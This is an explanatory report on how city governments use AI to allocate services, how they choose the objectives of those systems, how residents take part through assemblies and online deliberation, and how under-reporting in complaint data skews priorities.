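# Aligning city AI systems with the interests of many residents

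## What city AI systems decide and where residents' interests conflict

City governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to time traffic signals, choose which buildings to inspect, rank families for housing aid and answer residents' questions. Many of these systems allocate something scarce, such as green-light time, inspectors' time or housing vouchers, so helping one resident often makes another wait longer.

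New York shows the range of these decisions well because it is one of few cities that publish which algorithms their agencies use, according to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026). City law requires agencies to report every tool that analyses data using machine learning or similar methods, helps make a decision, and materially affects the public. The latest report, the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), lists 86 tools at 19 agencies for 2025, up from 31 tools at 11 agencies in 2022. The total overstates how much AI decides. The health department reported the most tools, 17, but more than half of them process genetic sequences in its laboratory. Another entry on the list is for a single use of Google's Gemini to draw an icon for a phone app. A smaller group of tools matters for conflicts between residents, and these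 tools make roughly four kinds of decision.

### Four kinds of decision

Some systems divide time or staff. Midtown in Motion, which New York has run since July 2011, measures vehicle travel times in central Manhattan, grades congestion on four levels from light to heavy, and picks a signal plan for that level. For the November 2025 election, the city's Civic Engagement Commission used a formula to divide interpreters among polling places. It assigned every eligible language at least one site, and set each language's share of sites in proportion to its share of the voting-age citizens who speak limited English. Cities face the same sort of problem when they assign repair crews and set school timetables.

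Other systems rank cases. New York's child welfare agency has 100 housing vouchers for families who already receive its preventive services. Since April 2023, a model has estimated how likely each family is to apply for and qualify for a homeless shelter within 12 months, and staff receive a monthly list ranked by risk. The agency also finds candidates in other ways, and a service provider meets the family before anyone offers a voucher. Systems that screen benefit applications for fraud or error also rank cases, but a high rank in those systems puts the applicant under suspicion.

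A third group of systems singles out people or places. New York's noise cameras, in use since January 2025, record loud vehicles, separate muffler noise from honking and, when possible, read the number plate. Staff check the recording before deciding whether to issue a summons. Police face recognition and gunshot detection also belong to this group. Residents sometimes welcome the attention. Since October 2025, a city outreach unit has used a 0-to-100 risk score for tenant harassment to decide where to knock on doors. The unit receives scores only for buildings with at least 11 flats, at least half of them rent-regulated, so a ten-flat building is not on its list even if it has the same bad landlord as one that is.

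The newest systems answer residents or act for them. A chatbot at New York's youth department handles about 2,100 requests a day by matching each question to an answer that staff wrote in advance. Some cities now connect their chatbots to map data so that residents can ask about places (Quinlan 2026, *Cities are giving their AI chatbots a new dimension*). An AI agent can also carry out steps itself. When a resident texts the city a photo of a pothole, software described in *Next Level Responsiveness* (Goldsmith and Swope 2026) identifies the fault and its location and opens a repair request. The Salt Lake Valley's emergency centre in Utah planned to use an AI agent for routine non-emergency calls from December 4, 2026, and to leave 911 calls with human dispatchers (KSL, *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*).

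In this last group, residents compete for the attention of staff. The youth department wants its chatbot to answer simple questions so that employees have time for hard ones. That helps people with complicated problems if they can get past the chatbot, but it may hurt people who struggle to put a question in writing. In Riverside, California, where the 311 line for non-emergency requests now has an optional AI service, 93% of callers choose a human instead, according to TechSpot's *A California city built a $50,000 AI for its 311 line* (2026).

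### How widely cities use AI

Reliable figures on AI adoption are scarce. The Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025) found that 95% of the English councils that replied between December 2024 and February 2025 were using AI or exploring it. But only a third of councils replied, and the association warns against treating them as representative. Councils with something to report may well have been more likely to reply. Half of the respondents were just starting out with AI. Generative AI, which produces text and images, was the most common type at 83%, while 20% used predictive AI, which forecasts an outcome for a person or assigns people to a service.

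American surveys show a similar pattern. WisBusiness' *Local government leaders report limited AI usage* (2026) reports that 49% of Wisconsin city and village leaders use AI occasionally and 16% use it frequently. Of those who use it, 58% use only internal tools for tasks such as drafting emails, 13% offer the public something like a chatbot, and 2% apply AI to large and complex problems. Most of these places are small, so the survey is weak evidence about big cities. In an earlier survey by UMD iSchool, the University of Maryland's information school, AI was a high priority for 5.4% of the 634 local government respondents. LPIP Hub's *AI in Local Government*, a British review of 101 published case studies, likewise found the strongest new use in note-taking, transcription, drafting, translation and chatbots.

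This evidence suggests that cities commonly use AI for office help and much less often to rank or single out residents, though it is not enough to estimate reliable shares for cities in general. A rare type of system can still be important, since one traffic signal system affects everyone who crosses midtown Manhattan.

### Advising and acting alone

For the 2025 list, New York City began asking agencies how much each tool does on its own, after feedback sessions at four library branches in Queens. The city's Office of Technology & Innovation distinguishes four levels of autonomy.

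| Level | What the tool may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | Nothing by itself: staff use or ignore its output at will | Risk list for housing vouchers |
| Supervised | Act once an employee gives permission | Noise cameras |
| Monitored | Act unless an employee overrides it | Midtown in Motion |
| Fully autonomous | Act without any employee | Youth department chatbot |

A system's level of autonomy has little to do with the stakes. Automatic captions for televised council hearings count as fully autonomous, while a model that predicts severe harm to children counts as informative. New York's child welfare agency, which uses that model, opens about 50,000 investigations a year and has the staff to give about 3,000 of them an extra quality review. The model picks the cases with the highest predicted risk. Reviewers decide how to handle those cases, but the other 47,000 never reach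 them, so in practice the model decides which families go without the extra review.

Relying on human judgement has risks too. Homebase, New York's programme for preventing homelessness, gives applicants points for their answers to a questionnaire, and those above a threshold qualify for fuller help, including money and a case manager. Workers can override a limited number of results with a supervisor's permission. The city adopted the scoring because research had shown that staff could not accurately predict who would end up in a shelter. Goldsmith and Yang (2026), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, argue that AI moves officials' discretion within government more than it removes it. Their paper is conceptual and uses cases only as illustrations, but Homebase fits their argument. Much of the judgement that caseworkers once exercised now lies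 with whoever set the points and the threshold. A resident who wants to influence the outcome has to reach those people, and few applicants will know who they are.

### Choosing an objective

The most important choice in designing a city AI system is its objective, the quantity its builders design it to raise or lower. For example, New York's fire department prioritizes inspections by scoring about 330,000 buildings from one (highest risk) to nine (lowest). The score combines the chance that a fire starts with the chance that it injures or kills someone. Within each score, buildings with more residents come first.

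If a tower with 300 residents and a row house with six both have a score of three, inspectors go to the tower first. The objective is, roughly, the number of people an inspection protects, and by that standard the order is right. But the family in the row house waits longer because it has fewer neighbours. If the department instead tried to keep the longest gap between inspections as short as possible, the row house would get its turn however few people lived there, and some tower residents would wait longer. Even a perfect forecast of every fire would not settle whether the department should prioritize buildings by number of residents or give each household an equal claim. Whoever chooses the objective decides this, and so places some residents' interests above others' before the software scores any building.

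The same thing happens with measures that sound neutral. Surveys in Sugar Land, a Texas suburb of 120,000 people, found that residents were satisfied with every city service except public transport. The city paid for an on-demand van service, and satisfaction with transport rose by 50%. Goldsmith and Swope say there is no correct answer to whether that rise justified a $10 million investment, and that local leaders have to decide based on their community's values. They still recommend satisfaction per dollar as a powerful tool for shaping budgets. The measure is useful, but if every survey response carries equal weight, a resident who is mildly pleased to see the vans can count for as much as one who has no other way to reach a doctor.

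### Preferences, interests and rights

The van example mixes up residents' preferences and their interests, which a city needs to keep apart. A preference is what people say they want, and an interest is what is good for them, whether or not they ask for it. A tenant may prefer not to let a fire inspector in on a working morning but still have a strong interest in the building being safe from fire. Preferences are easier to collect, and a city that follows them avoids telling residents what is good for them. But people can only state preferences about things they know of, and few residents know that their building has a risk score. A city can consider the interests of residents who don't know about the score, but somebody has to judge those interests on their behalf, and officials can mistake their own convenience for the public good.

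A right is a claim that a city may not trade away, however much other people would gain. A city can weigh preferences and interests against one another inside the objective, but a right is a constraint that removes certain options before any weighing starts. If the fire department could protect more people in total by never inspecting the homes of a religious minority, the right to equal treatment would still rule that plan out.

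People disagree about which claims should count as rights. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Montréal, proposes a list for systems that affect public space. It includes notice that a system is in use, real power in decisions about it, documents that people can understand, and a way to contest the result, along with some outright prohibitions. Most of these rights concern how a city decides and leave it free to choose among many outcomes. This restraint is sensible because each additional right reduces the number of plans a city can choose from, and if every strong interest became a right, there might be no permissible way to time a traffic light.

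### Alignment without a single user

In AI research, alignment usually means that a system does what its user or developer intends. A person who asks a chatbot for a summary can judge the result and complain if it is bad. A city's system has no equivalent user, because a department buys it, a vendor often builds it, and most of the people it affects, such as a family far down the voucher list, never use it.

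For a city, alignment has two parts. The city must be able to defend the system's objective and the limits on it to a public that disagrees, and the system must actually pursue that objective within those limits. A system can do very well by the department's measure and still fail the first part. Goldsmith and Swope similarly argue that patching a pothole after a complaint closes the ticket, but responsiveness requires understanding what residents care about. A vendor may use yet another measure, such as the share of calls its software completes without staff.

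Cities often struggle to notice the difference. According to the Local Government Association, 68% of the English councils that use or explore AI were paying outside suppliers for it or in the process of buying it. Of the councils dealing with suppliers, 61% had at least moderate trouble understanding how AI is embedded in a product. New York's outreach staff use commercial data on residents to find people who may qualify for benefits, but the city's public entries describe the training and input data only as part of the vendors' proprietary processes. Renée Cummings, a data ethicist, advises city managers not to buy what they can't govern, in an opinion piece for ICMA, their professional association.

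Mushkani argues for what he calls pluralistic alignment, in which a city draws out residents' differing values, represents them without reducing them to a single target, and then negotiates standards. But a junction can run only one signal plan at a time, so either the bus or the pedestrian has to go first. His approach makes more sense for the process around the system, where a city can record who objected and why, and reopen the choice later.

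Because some residents will lose under any decision, it is unrealistic to require everyone to agree. A more realistic standard is legitimacy. A decision is legitimate if even the people who lose by it have good reason to accept it. Perceived legitimacy is whether they do accept it, and a decision can have one without the other. Residents may not object to a system that treats them badly if they have never heard of it, or they may reject a fair one after a single frightening news story.

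Political scientists usually trace legitimacy to three sources. People may have had a say in the decision, directly or through representatives. The procedure may have been fair and open, with reasons that anyone can inspect and a way to object. Or the results may be good, such as fewer fires, shorter waits, and families who keep their homes. City governments find it most natural to cite results, and results matter a great deal, since a system that sends inspectors to the wrong buildings helps no one, however well the city consulted residents. But good results on average are a weak argument to the family in the row house, whose inspection came late so that others' could come early. The city can offer that family an honest account of how it chose the order and a chance to change it.

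## Giving residents a say in whether and how a system is used

Before a city asks residents about an AI system, it decides what they may change, who takes part, and what officials must do with their answers. These decisions limit what residents can achieve, however well the meetings go. If a housing department asks tenants only about the wording of its letters, their answers won't affect which families it helps first.

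### What residents may change

The broadest question a city can ask residents is whether to have the system. A narrower question is what the system's objective should be if it is used, for example whether fire inspectors should start with the buildings that house the most people or with those that have waited longest. The narrowest questions are about settings, such as the score above which a person reviews a case.

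A system's settings can still matter a lot. In 2026 Snohomish County, Washington, asked a group of residents to propose rules for its use of AI. Some wanted the county to stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, while others preferred a limit closer to 5%, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). For a system that handles 10,000 cases a year, the higher limit would allow up to 1,000 more errors. But a resident who thinks software should not handle these cases at all can't say so by choosing between 5% and 15%. That resident needs to be asked whether the city should use the system at all, and asked early, because a city can turn down a system much more easily before it has signed a contract and trained its staff.

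Researchers who called their AI projects participatory used to ask participants mostly narrow questions. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) examined 80 papers on such projects. All 80 projects let people influence the user interface, such as how the system explains its results. Only eight involved people in deciding the system's scope and purpose, and only eight let them comment on the model, including its objective and decision thresholds. None let participants rule out AI. That partly reflects how the papers were chosen, since a project whose participants had rejected AI would probably never have become a paper about designing it.

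Most of these projects were also brief. Sixty-eight of the 80 collected people's preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role play, and 57 of those did so only once. Project leads picked the participants in 74 projects. Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 of the papers' authors, many of whom had wanted to do more but lacked time, money or their managers' support. One said that "participatory" often meant two hours, but argued that this was better than nothing.

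In *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025) saw limited evidence that participatory design leads to responsible AI. They also warned of "pseudo-participation", in which people only choose among or evaluate options that someone else has set. One of their proposals is to write participation into contracts, because most public agencies buy their AI from vendors. Amsterdam's procurement strategy, for example, requires vendors to show how they will engage citizens throughout a project, though the city was still working out how to judge their answers.

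Some recent public exercises have been much more ambitious than the projects in the 2023 review, with residents meeting for several full days and writing rules for all of a local government's AI. But these are a few prominent cases, and nobody has repeated the count of 80 papers, so it is hard to say whether ordinary practice has changed.

### Who takes part

The easiest way to choose participants is to announce a public meeting and let whoever is interested turn up. Mackey Guenther, who used to collect public feedback for the city of Edmonds, Washington, told KNKX that older, retired homeowners are often overrepresented at such events, while younger working families are absent. Volunteers are strongly interested and sometimes knowledgeable, but a city that treats a show of hands at a weekday meeting as public opinion gives extra weight to people with free time.

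A city can consult the people a system affects most through a body such as a standing panel, which meets regularly and comments on departments' plans as they are proposed. Amsterdam's Participation Council, for example, advises the city on behalf of benefit recipients. Panel members have time to learn how a system works, and they can notice when officials break a promise from the previous year. The drawback is that a few people speak for a large group for a long time, and they may grow close to the officials they advise.

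Workshops are shorter than panels and can reach people who would never join one. Fontes and Jansen (2025), in *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities*, describe a series held in Amsterdam in 2023 with 30 participants, mainly elderly residents and representatives of youth organisations. Participants first filled in a survey about privacy and could change their answers during the session. They then used picture cards to discuss the risks and benefits of surveillance, recommendation tools and AI-generated content. In the main exercise, groups designed acceptable versions of three city systems: air quality monitoring, digital identity for public transport, and video surveillance. For each system, they considered what data it would generate, how the city would collect the data, who would benefit, whether people should receive anything in return, and what safeguards it needed.

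Participants in the exercise rejected sensors in private or semi-private spaces whatever the benefits, and they ruled out predictive systems for law enforcement. Most respondents (94–96%) accepted air quality sensors in public spaces. The researchers also collected 331 complete survey responses online. These samples are too small to establish what Amsterdam as a whole wants, but a city can learn from a workshop which objections to expect and why.

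A third option is to draw participants by lot, as courts do with jurors. Cities call such a group a citizens' jury, a citizens' assembly or a civic assembly. Organisers send invitations to thousands of random addresses and select among those who accept, so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex, ethnicity and neighbourhood. Members hear from experts, discuss the issue in small groups, draft recommendations and vote on them. Organisers usually pay members, and some provide childcare, so that people with jobs and families can come.

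The lottery reduces self-selection but doesn't remove it, because people can still decline the invitation. The draw can also miss small groups of residents by chance. Suppose 5% of residents have had a benefit claim wrongly flagged. If a city draws 29 people purely at random, the chance that none of them has had this happen is 0.95 to the power of 29, or about 23%. With 59 people, the chance falls to about 5%. Organisers can reserve places for particular groups, but only based on traits they think to ask about. When a system mainly affects a small minority, a city therefore has good reason to consult that minority separately, even if it also holds an assembly.

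### What officials must do with the answer

Most participation produces advice. In the Liverpool City Region in England, 59 residents took part in an assembly on data and AI in 2025. Organisers recruited them through a randomised mail-out and balanced the group by factors including disability and familiarity with AI, according to Civic Data Cooperative's *Liverpool City Region Residents' Assembly on Data and AI Innovation*. After an online warm-up and four full days, the group produced a charter with 11 principles. The region's mayor backs the charter, and its Combined Authority funds the body that set up the assembly, according to the University of Liverpool's *First-of-its-kind AI Charter* (2025).

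Civic Data Cooperative's *The Liverpool City Region Community Charter on Data and AI* (2025) calls its principles "a request" and notes that they do not override legal responsibilities. Organisations in the region are meant to use them when planning and evaluating projects. A hospital or council that ignores the charter may be embarrassed, but residents can't use it to stop a project.

Residents have more say when the council must respond publicly to each recommendation and give reasons for any it rejects. For its 2023–24 assembly on a community plan, the City of Burnaby in British Columbia promised a formal response to every recommendation and arranged for members to meet again to comment on the draft plan. In California, Culver City promised a public response to 42 recommendations from an assembly on its budget process. The council can still refuse a recommendation, but residents can dispute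 its reasons at the next meeting or election.

Residents have the most say when they can veto a system or make a binding decision about it, but an assembly alone rarely gives them that power. School of Cities, a University of Toronto institute, reports that the permanent citizens' assembly in Paris drafted a bill with the municipality's help and that the city council passed it directly into law, so the council still had the final vote. In Lexington, Kentucky, the council approved an assembly's recommendations, but any change to the city's charter still needs a majority in a referendum, according to LexingtonKY.news' *Council approves civic assembly recommendations on pay, charter review*. It makes sense to have an assembly propose a few basic rules and a referendum decide on them, but no city could hold a referendum on each of dozens of algorithms.

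A veto for the people a system affects most is appealing when the system could seriously harm them, but less so when every option harms someone. If bus passengers and pedestrians could each veto a new signal plan, the existing plan would stay in place, and the people who benefit from it would keep their advantage.

### A citizens' assembly on AI in Snohomish County

Snohomish County's assembly is the clearest recent case of residents chosen by lottery deliberating on a government's own AI. The county has more than 870,000 people. Its council voted 3–1 to hold the assembly, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). Civic Genius, a nonprofit, ran it with money from five foundations.

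Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article written in partnership with a government procurement company, describes how Civic Genius recruited residents. Civic Genius mailed 15,000 letters and hand-delivered about 250 more to social service organisations and care providers, partly to reach people without a permanent address. It selected 40 residents, of whom 32 came on the first day and 29 stayed to the end. Each received $500 for about 40 hours, roughly $12.50 an hour. Stipends for the 29 totalled $14,500, but staff, experts and mailing must have cost much more.

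Over three weekends, members questioned experts in technology and law, acted out scenes such as a heart attack patient calling an automated operator that was slow to understand, and posted draft recommendations on the walls for others to comment on. They then voted anonymously by phone. Thirty-five recommendations received the 80% support needed to pass.

Members agreed that humans should always make the final decision and that the county should tell residents when they are dealing with AI. They also wanted an employee to check any algorithmic result that harms a resident, and the resident to have a way to appeal. They called for an oversight board of technical experts, community members and county staff to classify each system by risk and plan its audits.

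The 80% threshold ensured broad agreement, but it favoured recommendations that few people would oppose. Members agreed unanimously on just one, that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution, which leaves open who decides what is best. A proposal to use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments or job classes got 79%, which is 23 votes if all 29 members voted, one short of the 24 needed. The final report still listed it among those with "broad support", but the result suggests that a high threshold works better for finding common rules than for settling a conflict, such as one between county workers and taxpayers.

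The assembly also met after the county had already started using some tools. When members saw a list that included number plate cameras and software that suggests questions to 911 operators, one asked why they were there at all. One member, Hillary Moralez, complained that the county had made many decisions without input from residents. She had hoped to stop everything but realized that this was not an option.

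Members also did not fully control the agenda. Jessica Rhodes, another member, said facilitators were dismissive when people raised the environmental impact of data centres. Civic Genius replied that it had to keep the discussion on what the county controls directly. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some argument the facilitators added them as an appendix. The county executive kept all county employees from speaking to the assembly, to protect its independence, but this meant members wrote rules for staff they could not question.

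The county's response has been friendly but noncommittal. *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) reports that Jared Mead, a council member who supported the assembly, said the council probably couldn't adopt every recommendation but that it would be disappointing to file them away. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that the council recognised the assembly's work in July 2026, which doesn't by itself change any rules. The council was also expected to say which proposals it would and would not implement, and why. Those answers will be better evidence than the recognition of how much influence the 29 members had.

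### A million votes in Bowling Green

Online deliberation includes many more people than an assembly but gives each of them less time. The best-known recent example, in Bowling Green, Kentucky, relied on software at every stage, though it concerned the future of the city and its surrounding county rather than a particular AI system.

The county used Polis, an open-source platform. Participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. They can't reply to one another, which makes it harder to start an argument. The software arranges the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It places people who voted alike close together on a map and divides them into opinion groups. It can then look for statements that every group supports.

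One way to do this is to multiply the share that agrees in each group. Suppose one group has 900 people and another has 100. A statement supported by 95% of the large group and 25% of the small group has 88% support overall, but its product is 0.95 × 0.25, or about 0.24. A statement supported by 70% of both groups has less support overall but a product of 0.49, so it ranks higher. Ranking by overall support would put the first statement on top and hide the small group's objection. *Together, we'll build the BG of 2050*, a web page on a separate Bowling Green poll, lets readers try several ways to select statements and see how each one highlights different residents' views.

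Over 33 days in February and March 2025, 7,890 residents, about 5% of the county's population of roughly 150,000, cast 1,034,868 votes, according to Innovation Engine's *We Asked. You answered* (2025). Residents submitted about 4,000 ideas, but the average participant voted about 131 times and so saw only around 3% of them.

Google's AI then sorted the ideas into topics and summarized them. The project team estimated that this saved 28 days of work, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents’ ideas*. Innovation Engine, the local firm that produced the results, advised readers to verify the conclusions before basing decisions on them. This is sound advice because it is hard to notice that a summary has dropped a minority's objection without reading the original statements.

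Organisers were pleased by how much people agreed, and one told StateScoop that a high proportion of statements had at least 80% agreement. But participants judged each idea separately and without a budget. It is easy to support a better riverfront, more sidewalks and lower housing costs when nobody asks which should come first. The votes are good evidence of what residents would like, but we can learn little from them about what residents would give up to get it.

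The project stored no demographic data, which protected people's privacy and may have encouraged them to speak freely. But without that data, nobody can check how well the participants represented the county, including whether renters, immigrants or people without reliable internet access took part in proportion to their numbers.

The vote informed decisions in two ways. The county asked the federal government for money to redevelop the riverfront, an idea that had received over 80% positive feedback according to Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?*. Volunteer groups also reviewed the results along with their own ideas, and their recommendations became the nine priorities in Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), which was presented to the county's governing body on April 30, 2026. One priority includes the riverfront, and the first on the list is a shared branding effort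 for the region, which has some basis in the 237 ideas residents submitted about community pride and image. Residents also talked a lot about traffic on Scottsville Road and preparing for floods, but neither appears in the title of any priority. The volunteers may have had good reasons for these choices. Because the votes alone didn't determine the plan, a resident who voted for flood protection would have to ask the volunteers what those reasons were.

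### Comments written by AI

In any process that is open to everyone, one person can pretend to be many. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, tested this on a public consultation in Idaho about Medicaid, the American health programme for people with low incomes. He used a language model to write 1,001 comments and submitted them through the official website, where they made up more than half of all comments received. People he asked to tell the generated comments from genuine ones did no better than chance. He then told the government which comments were his so it could discard them.

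The model he used was primitive by today's standards. Now anyone with a grievance about a bus lane can produce hundreds of different, plausible letters in an afternoon, and a town clerk has less capacity to check them than a national agency does. AI can also help residents who struggle with written English make a genuine point, so a city would be wrong to reject every letter written with its help. The problem is one person posing as many, and a city can limit it by confirming that each comment comes from a different resident, or by weighing the reasons in the letters rather than their number. An assembly is less vulnerable to this because its organisers know who is taking part.

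Governments also use AI to reply to residents. HeraldNet reported that staff in Everett and Bellingham, Washington, used it to answer constituents' emails. If residents and officials both leave the writing to AI, a consultation can produce a long exchange without any resident having thought about the plan or any official having read the objections.

### Whether participation makes people accept decisions

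Cities often hope that people who have had a say will accept the outcome more readily. Apolitical reports that in a survey after the Bowling Green exercise, 83% of participants said it would lead to a better plan. That is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and people who expected little from the exercise were less likely to take part.

Experiments deal with this problem by randomly assigning how decisions are made. In *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010), the economist Benjamin Olken reported an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages. Some chose development projects at meetings of representatives and others by a direct vote of all villagers. Villagers who could vote directly were much more satisfied, knew more about the projects, and were more willing to contribute to them. But the choice of method had a much smaller effect on which projects the villages chose.

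Other experiments suggest that having a say does little to make people accept decisions that go against them. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues compared the effects of a fair procedure and a preferred outcome in survey and field experiments. Fair procedures made people more willing to accept a decision, but getting the outcome they wanted had by far the strongest influence. Neither study was about AI, and a village choosing a road or a well differs from a city buying fraud detection software. Still, an assembly probably won't win over most of the people who oppose a city's decision.

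Even a large rise in acceptance would only show perceived legitimacy. The Indonesian villagers were happier with roughly the same projects. They may have been right to be happier, because having a vote is itself a good reason to accept a decision. It may also be that officials can make people more content without changing anything they do. To distinguish these explanations, a city has to ask whether residents could have changed the result, which a satisfaction survey does not measure.

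Cities can be tempted to use participation to win approval for their plans. According to Fontes and Jansen, evaluations of Amsterdam's practice found that participation was often fragmented, came late in policymaking, and served mainly to consult residents or to legitimise plans. This is notable because Amsterdam has one of the more developed sets of rules for public algorithms. Late consultation can also backfire. Boston dropped a new school timetable designed by an algorithm after parents protested. The city could have learned of their objections much earlier.

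### Elected councils and direct participation

Cities already have elected councils, so a sceptic can reasonably ask why any of this is necessary. Every adult citizen can vote for a council, while a lottery gives 29 people a say and leaves out hundreds of thousands. Voters can remove a council member who makes a bad decision, but not a member of an assembly that has already disbanded. Councils also have to fit every decision into one budget, while an assembly on AI can recommend regular audits without saying which service should lose money to pay for them.

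This argument is strong when the council has made the decision. If members debate a plan to install police cameras, hear objections and vote in public, residents know whom to blame. But councils decide on few AI systems this way. A department may buy a system as part of a larger contract, or a vendor may add AI to software the city already uses. Mead told Sanford that most elected officials, himself included, don't have anything close to an idea of how government uses AI. Voters can hardly hold council members responsible for systems the members don't know about. And since an election covers policing, taxes, schools and much else, officials can learn almost nothing from its result about how the city should rank families for housing aid.

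Direct participation can help with these gaps without replacing the council. In Snohomish County, the council called the assembly, received its proposals and kept the final decision. According to Barrett and Greene, Mead thought the assembly members probably knew more about AI than any of the council members who would vote on their proposals. The assembly members also had no budget to protect or vendor to please. But they had no mandate from other residents, which is a good reason to make their conclusions advisory and to require a public reply.

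The balance should depend on the decision. For a system that sets traffic signals across a whole city, a council vote after an open debate may be enough, because the people affected are roughly the people who vote. For a system that screens benefit applicants, most voters will never experience its mistakes, and some of the people it affects may not be entitled to vote. A council can approve such a system without losing any seats, so elections protect those applicants much less than they protect drivers.

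## Measuring what residents want

Most residents will never sit in an assembly or speak at a council meeting. To find out what they want, a city can count their complaints, survey them, or have them choose between two options at a time.

Complaints and service requests are plentiful and easy to collect. New York's 311 system receives over three million a year. But a complaint reaches the city only if someone notices a problem, knows how to report it and expects the report to help. A survey can reach people who never complain but, like the votes in Bowling Green, it may not show what they would give up to get what they want. Asking people to choose between two options makes them consider a trade-off, such as losing parking spaces to gain a bus lane, but it limits them to the options someone else has written.

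### Few problems or few reports

If one neighbourhood reports ten fallen trees and another reports two, the second may have fewer fallen trees, or its residents may report fewer of the trees that fall. The city can't tell which from the totals, because a tree that nobody reports leaves no record. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) separates the two explanations using repeated reports of the same incident.

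Once someone has reported a fallen tree, the city knows it is there. How often other people then report the same tree shows how readily residents of that area report things. For each incident, the researchers counted the reports that came after the first one, until an inspector or crew responded or a time limit ran out. They left out repeat calls by the same person. The estimate is then a simple division:

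reporting rate = number of repeat reports ÷ total time observed

Suppose the city observes ten fallen trees in one neighbourhood for ten days each after the first report, and residents make 20 repeat reports. The rate is 20 ÷ 100, or 0.2 reports per tree per day. If people report independently and at a steady rate, the average wait for a first report is one divided by the rate, or five days. In a second neighbourhood with the same number of trees and days but only five repeat reports, the rate is 0.05 and the average wait is 20 days. More problems also go unreported in the second neighbourhood. If neighbours clear every fallen tree themselves after ten days, the chance that nobody reports it first is e^(−10 × rate), or about 14% in the first neighbourhood and 61% in the second.

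The researchers applied a fuller version of this method, which also adjusts for the type and severity of each problem, to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees from 2017 to 2020. They estimated that it took 2.2 days for a hazardous tree in poor condition to be first reported in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For root damage to pavements and sewers, which is harder to spot, the delays were 111 and 221 days. Reporting was faster in areas with more college graduates, higher incomes and a larger share of white residents. It was also faster in denser areas, where more people walk past each tree, but adjusting for density barely changed the other patterns.

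In *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions with a different method. They compared 9.6 million New York complaints with about a million city inspections, leaving out inspections that a complaint had probably triggered. Among neighbourhoods in the same condition, those with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents again reported more. The findings on age differ. In one study, areas with older residents reported more across all 139 types of complaint, while in the other they were slower to report problems with trees. A city therefore can't assume that one correction will work for every service.

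Complaints are informative, since neighbourhoods in worse condition reported more, but they are a poor guide by themselves. When Balachandar and colleagues predicted inspection results from both complaints and past inspections, the predictions correlated with the actual results 5.3 times as strongly as predictions from complaints alone.

Counting repeat reports can reveal under-reporting of a pothole that many strangers pass, but not of bedbugs in a flat, which only one household may see. Regular inspections could fill this gap, but Balachandar and colleagues had suitable inspection data for only five of the 139 types of complaint. Cities therefore know least about under-reporting of some problems inside residents' homes.

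### How following complaints rewards those who complain

New York's parks department sends inspectors to hazardous trees first, and also gives priority to trees with more reports and earlier reports. Each rule is reasonable, but together they give neighbourhoods that report quickly a double advantage, because their trees join the queue sooner and receive more reports while they wait. If two equally dangerous trees fall on the same morning in different neighbourhoods, crews can reach them on different days, even if nobody at the department favours either neighbourhood.

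An AI system that sorts complaints can repeat this pattern and still pass a fairness test. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), a proposal for sorting New York's complaints with AI, measures equity by comparing how many cases the system escalates with how many complaints each area files. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 100 rat infestations each, but one files 90 complaints and the other 30. A system that escalates a third of each neighbourhood's complaints treats them equally by this measure, but it escalates 30 cases in the first and only 10 in the second. The proposal acknowledges that its measure inherits gaps in reporting unless the city corrects the data first.

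Liu and colleagues suggest that agencies change their own schedules, which is easier than changing the public's habits. An agency could rank incidents by when they probously happened instead of when someone reported them, send more crews to areas that report slowly, or inspect those areas without waiting for a call. The parks department was considering all three. But someone who reported a problem may then wait longer so that a crew can help someone who didn't.

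Reporting can also change when a city redesigns its reporting system. New York's 311 app now has an AI search. In *The 311 app has AI now. It kinda sucks*, Donnelly (2026) describes a frustrating experience using it after a sewer backup filled his building with a foul smell. If the search leads people to give up, the city could mistake fewer complaints for fewer problems, though one bad experience doesn't show that the search reduces reporting.

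### Faster welfare decisions or fewer wrongful refusals

Surveys can cover people who never complain, but they raise the question of whose answers should count. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) studied this question in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*. They asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain whether they would accept faster AI decisions on welfare claims if the AI wrongly refused more applicants.

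The first study surveyed 987 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, sex and ethnicity. About a fifth were claiming welfare benefits. Participants read that public servants took eight weeks to decide a claim, and that an AI program would be one to six weeks faster but make 5% to 30% more false rejections. For each of the 36 combinations of speed and false rejections, they rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). Roughly half answered for themselves. Among the rest, claimants tried to answer as non-claimants would, and non-claimants as claimants would.

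On average, people who answered for themselves accepted 2.4 percentage points more false rejections for each week saved. In the second study, with 1,462 people in Britain, the figure was 5 points. That study was about Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, which nearly half the participants were claiming.

These results may be closer than they look. The American participants started from a wait of eight weeks and the British from four, so saving a week cut the wait by an eighth for the Americans and a quarter for the British. Both groups accepted about 0.2 points more false rejections for each 1% of the wait saved. The figure was also 0.2 in the third study, which described speed in percentages. If people respond to the share of the wait they save, a city that applied "2.4 points per week" to a benefit with a different waiting time would misjudge how many false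 rejections residents would accept for a faster decision. The wording adds doubt too, since "5% more false rejections" could mean five more per hundred claims or one-twentieth more than before.

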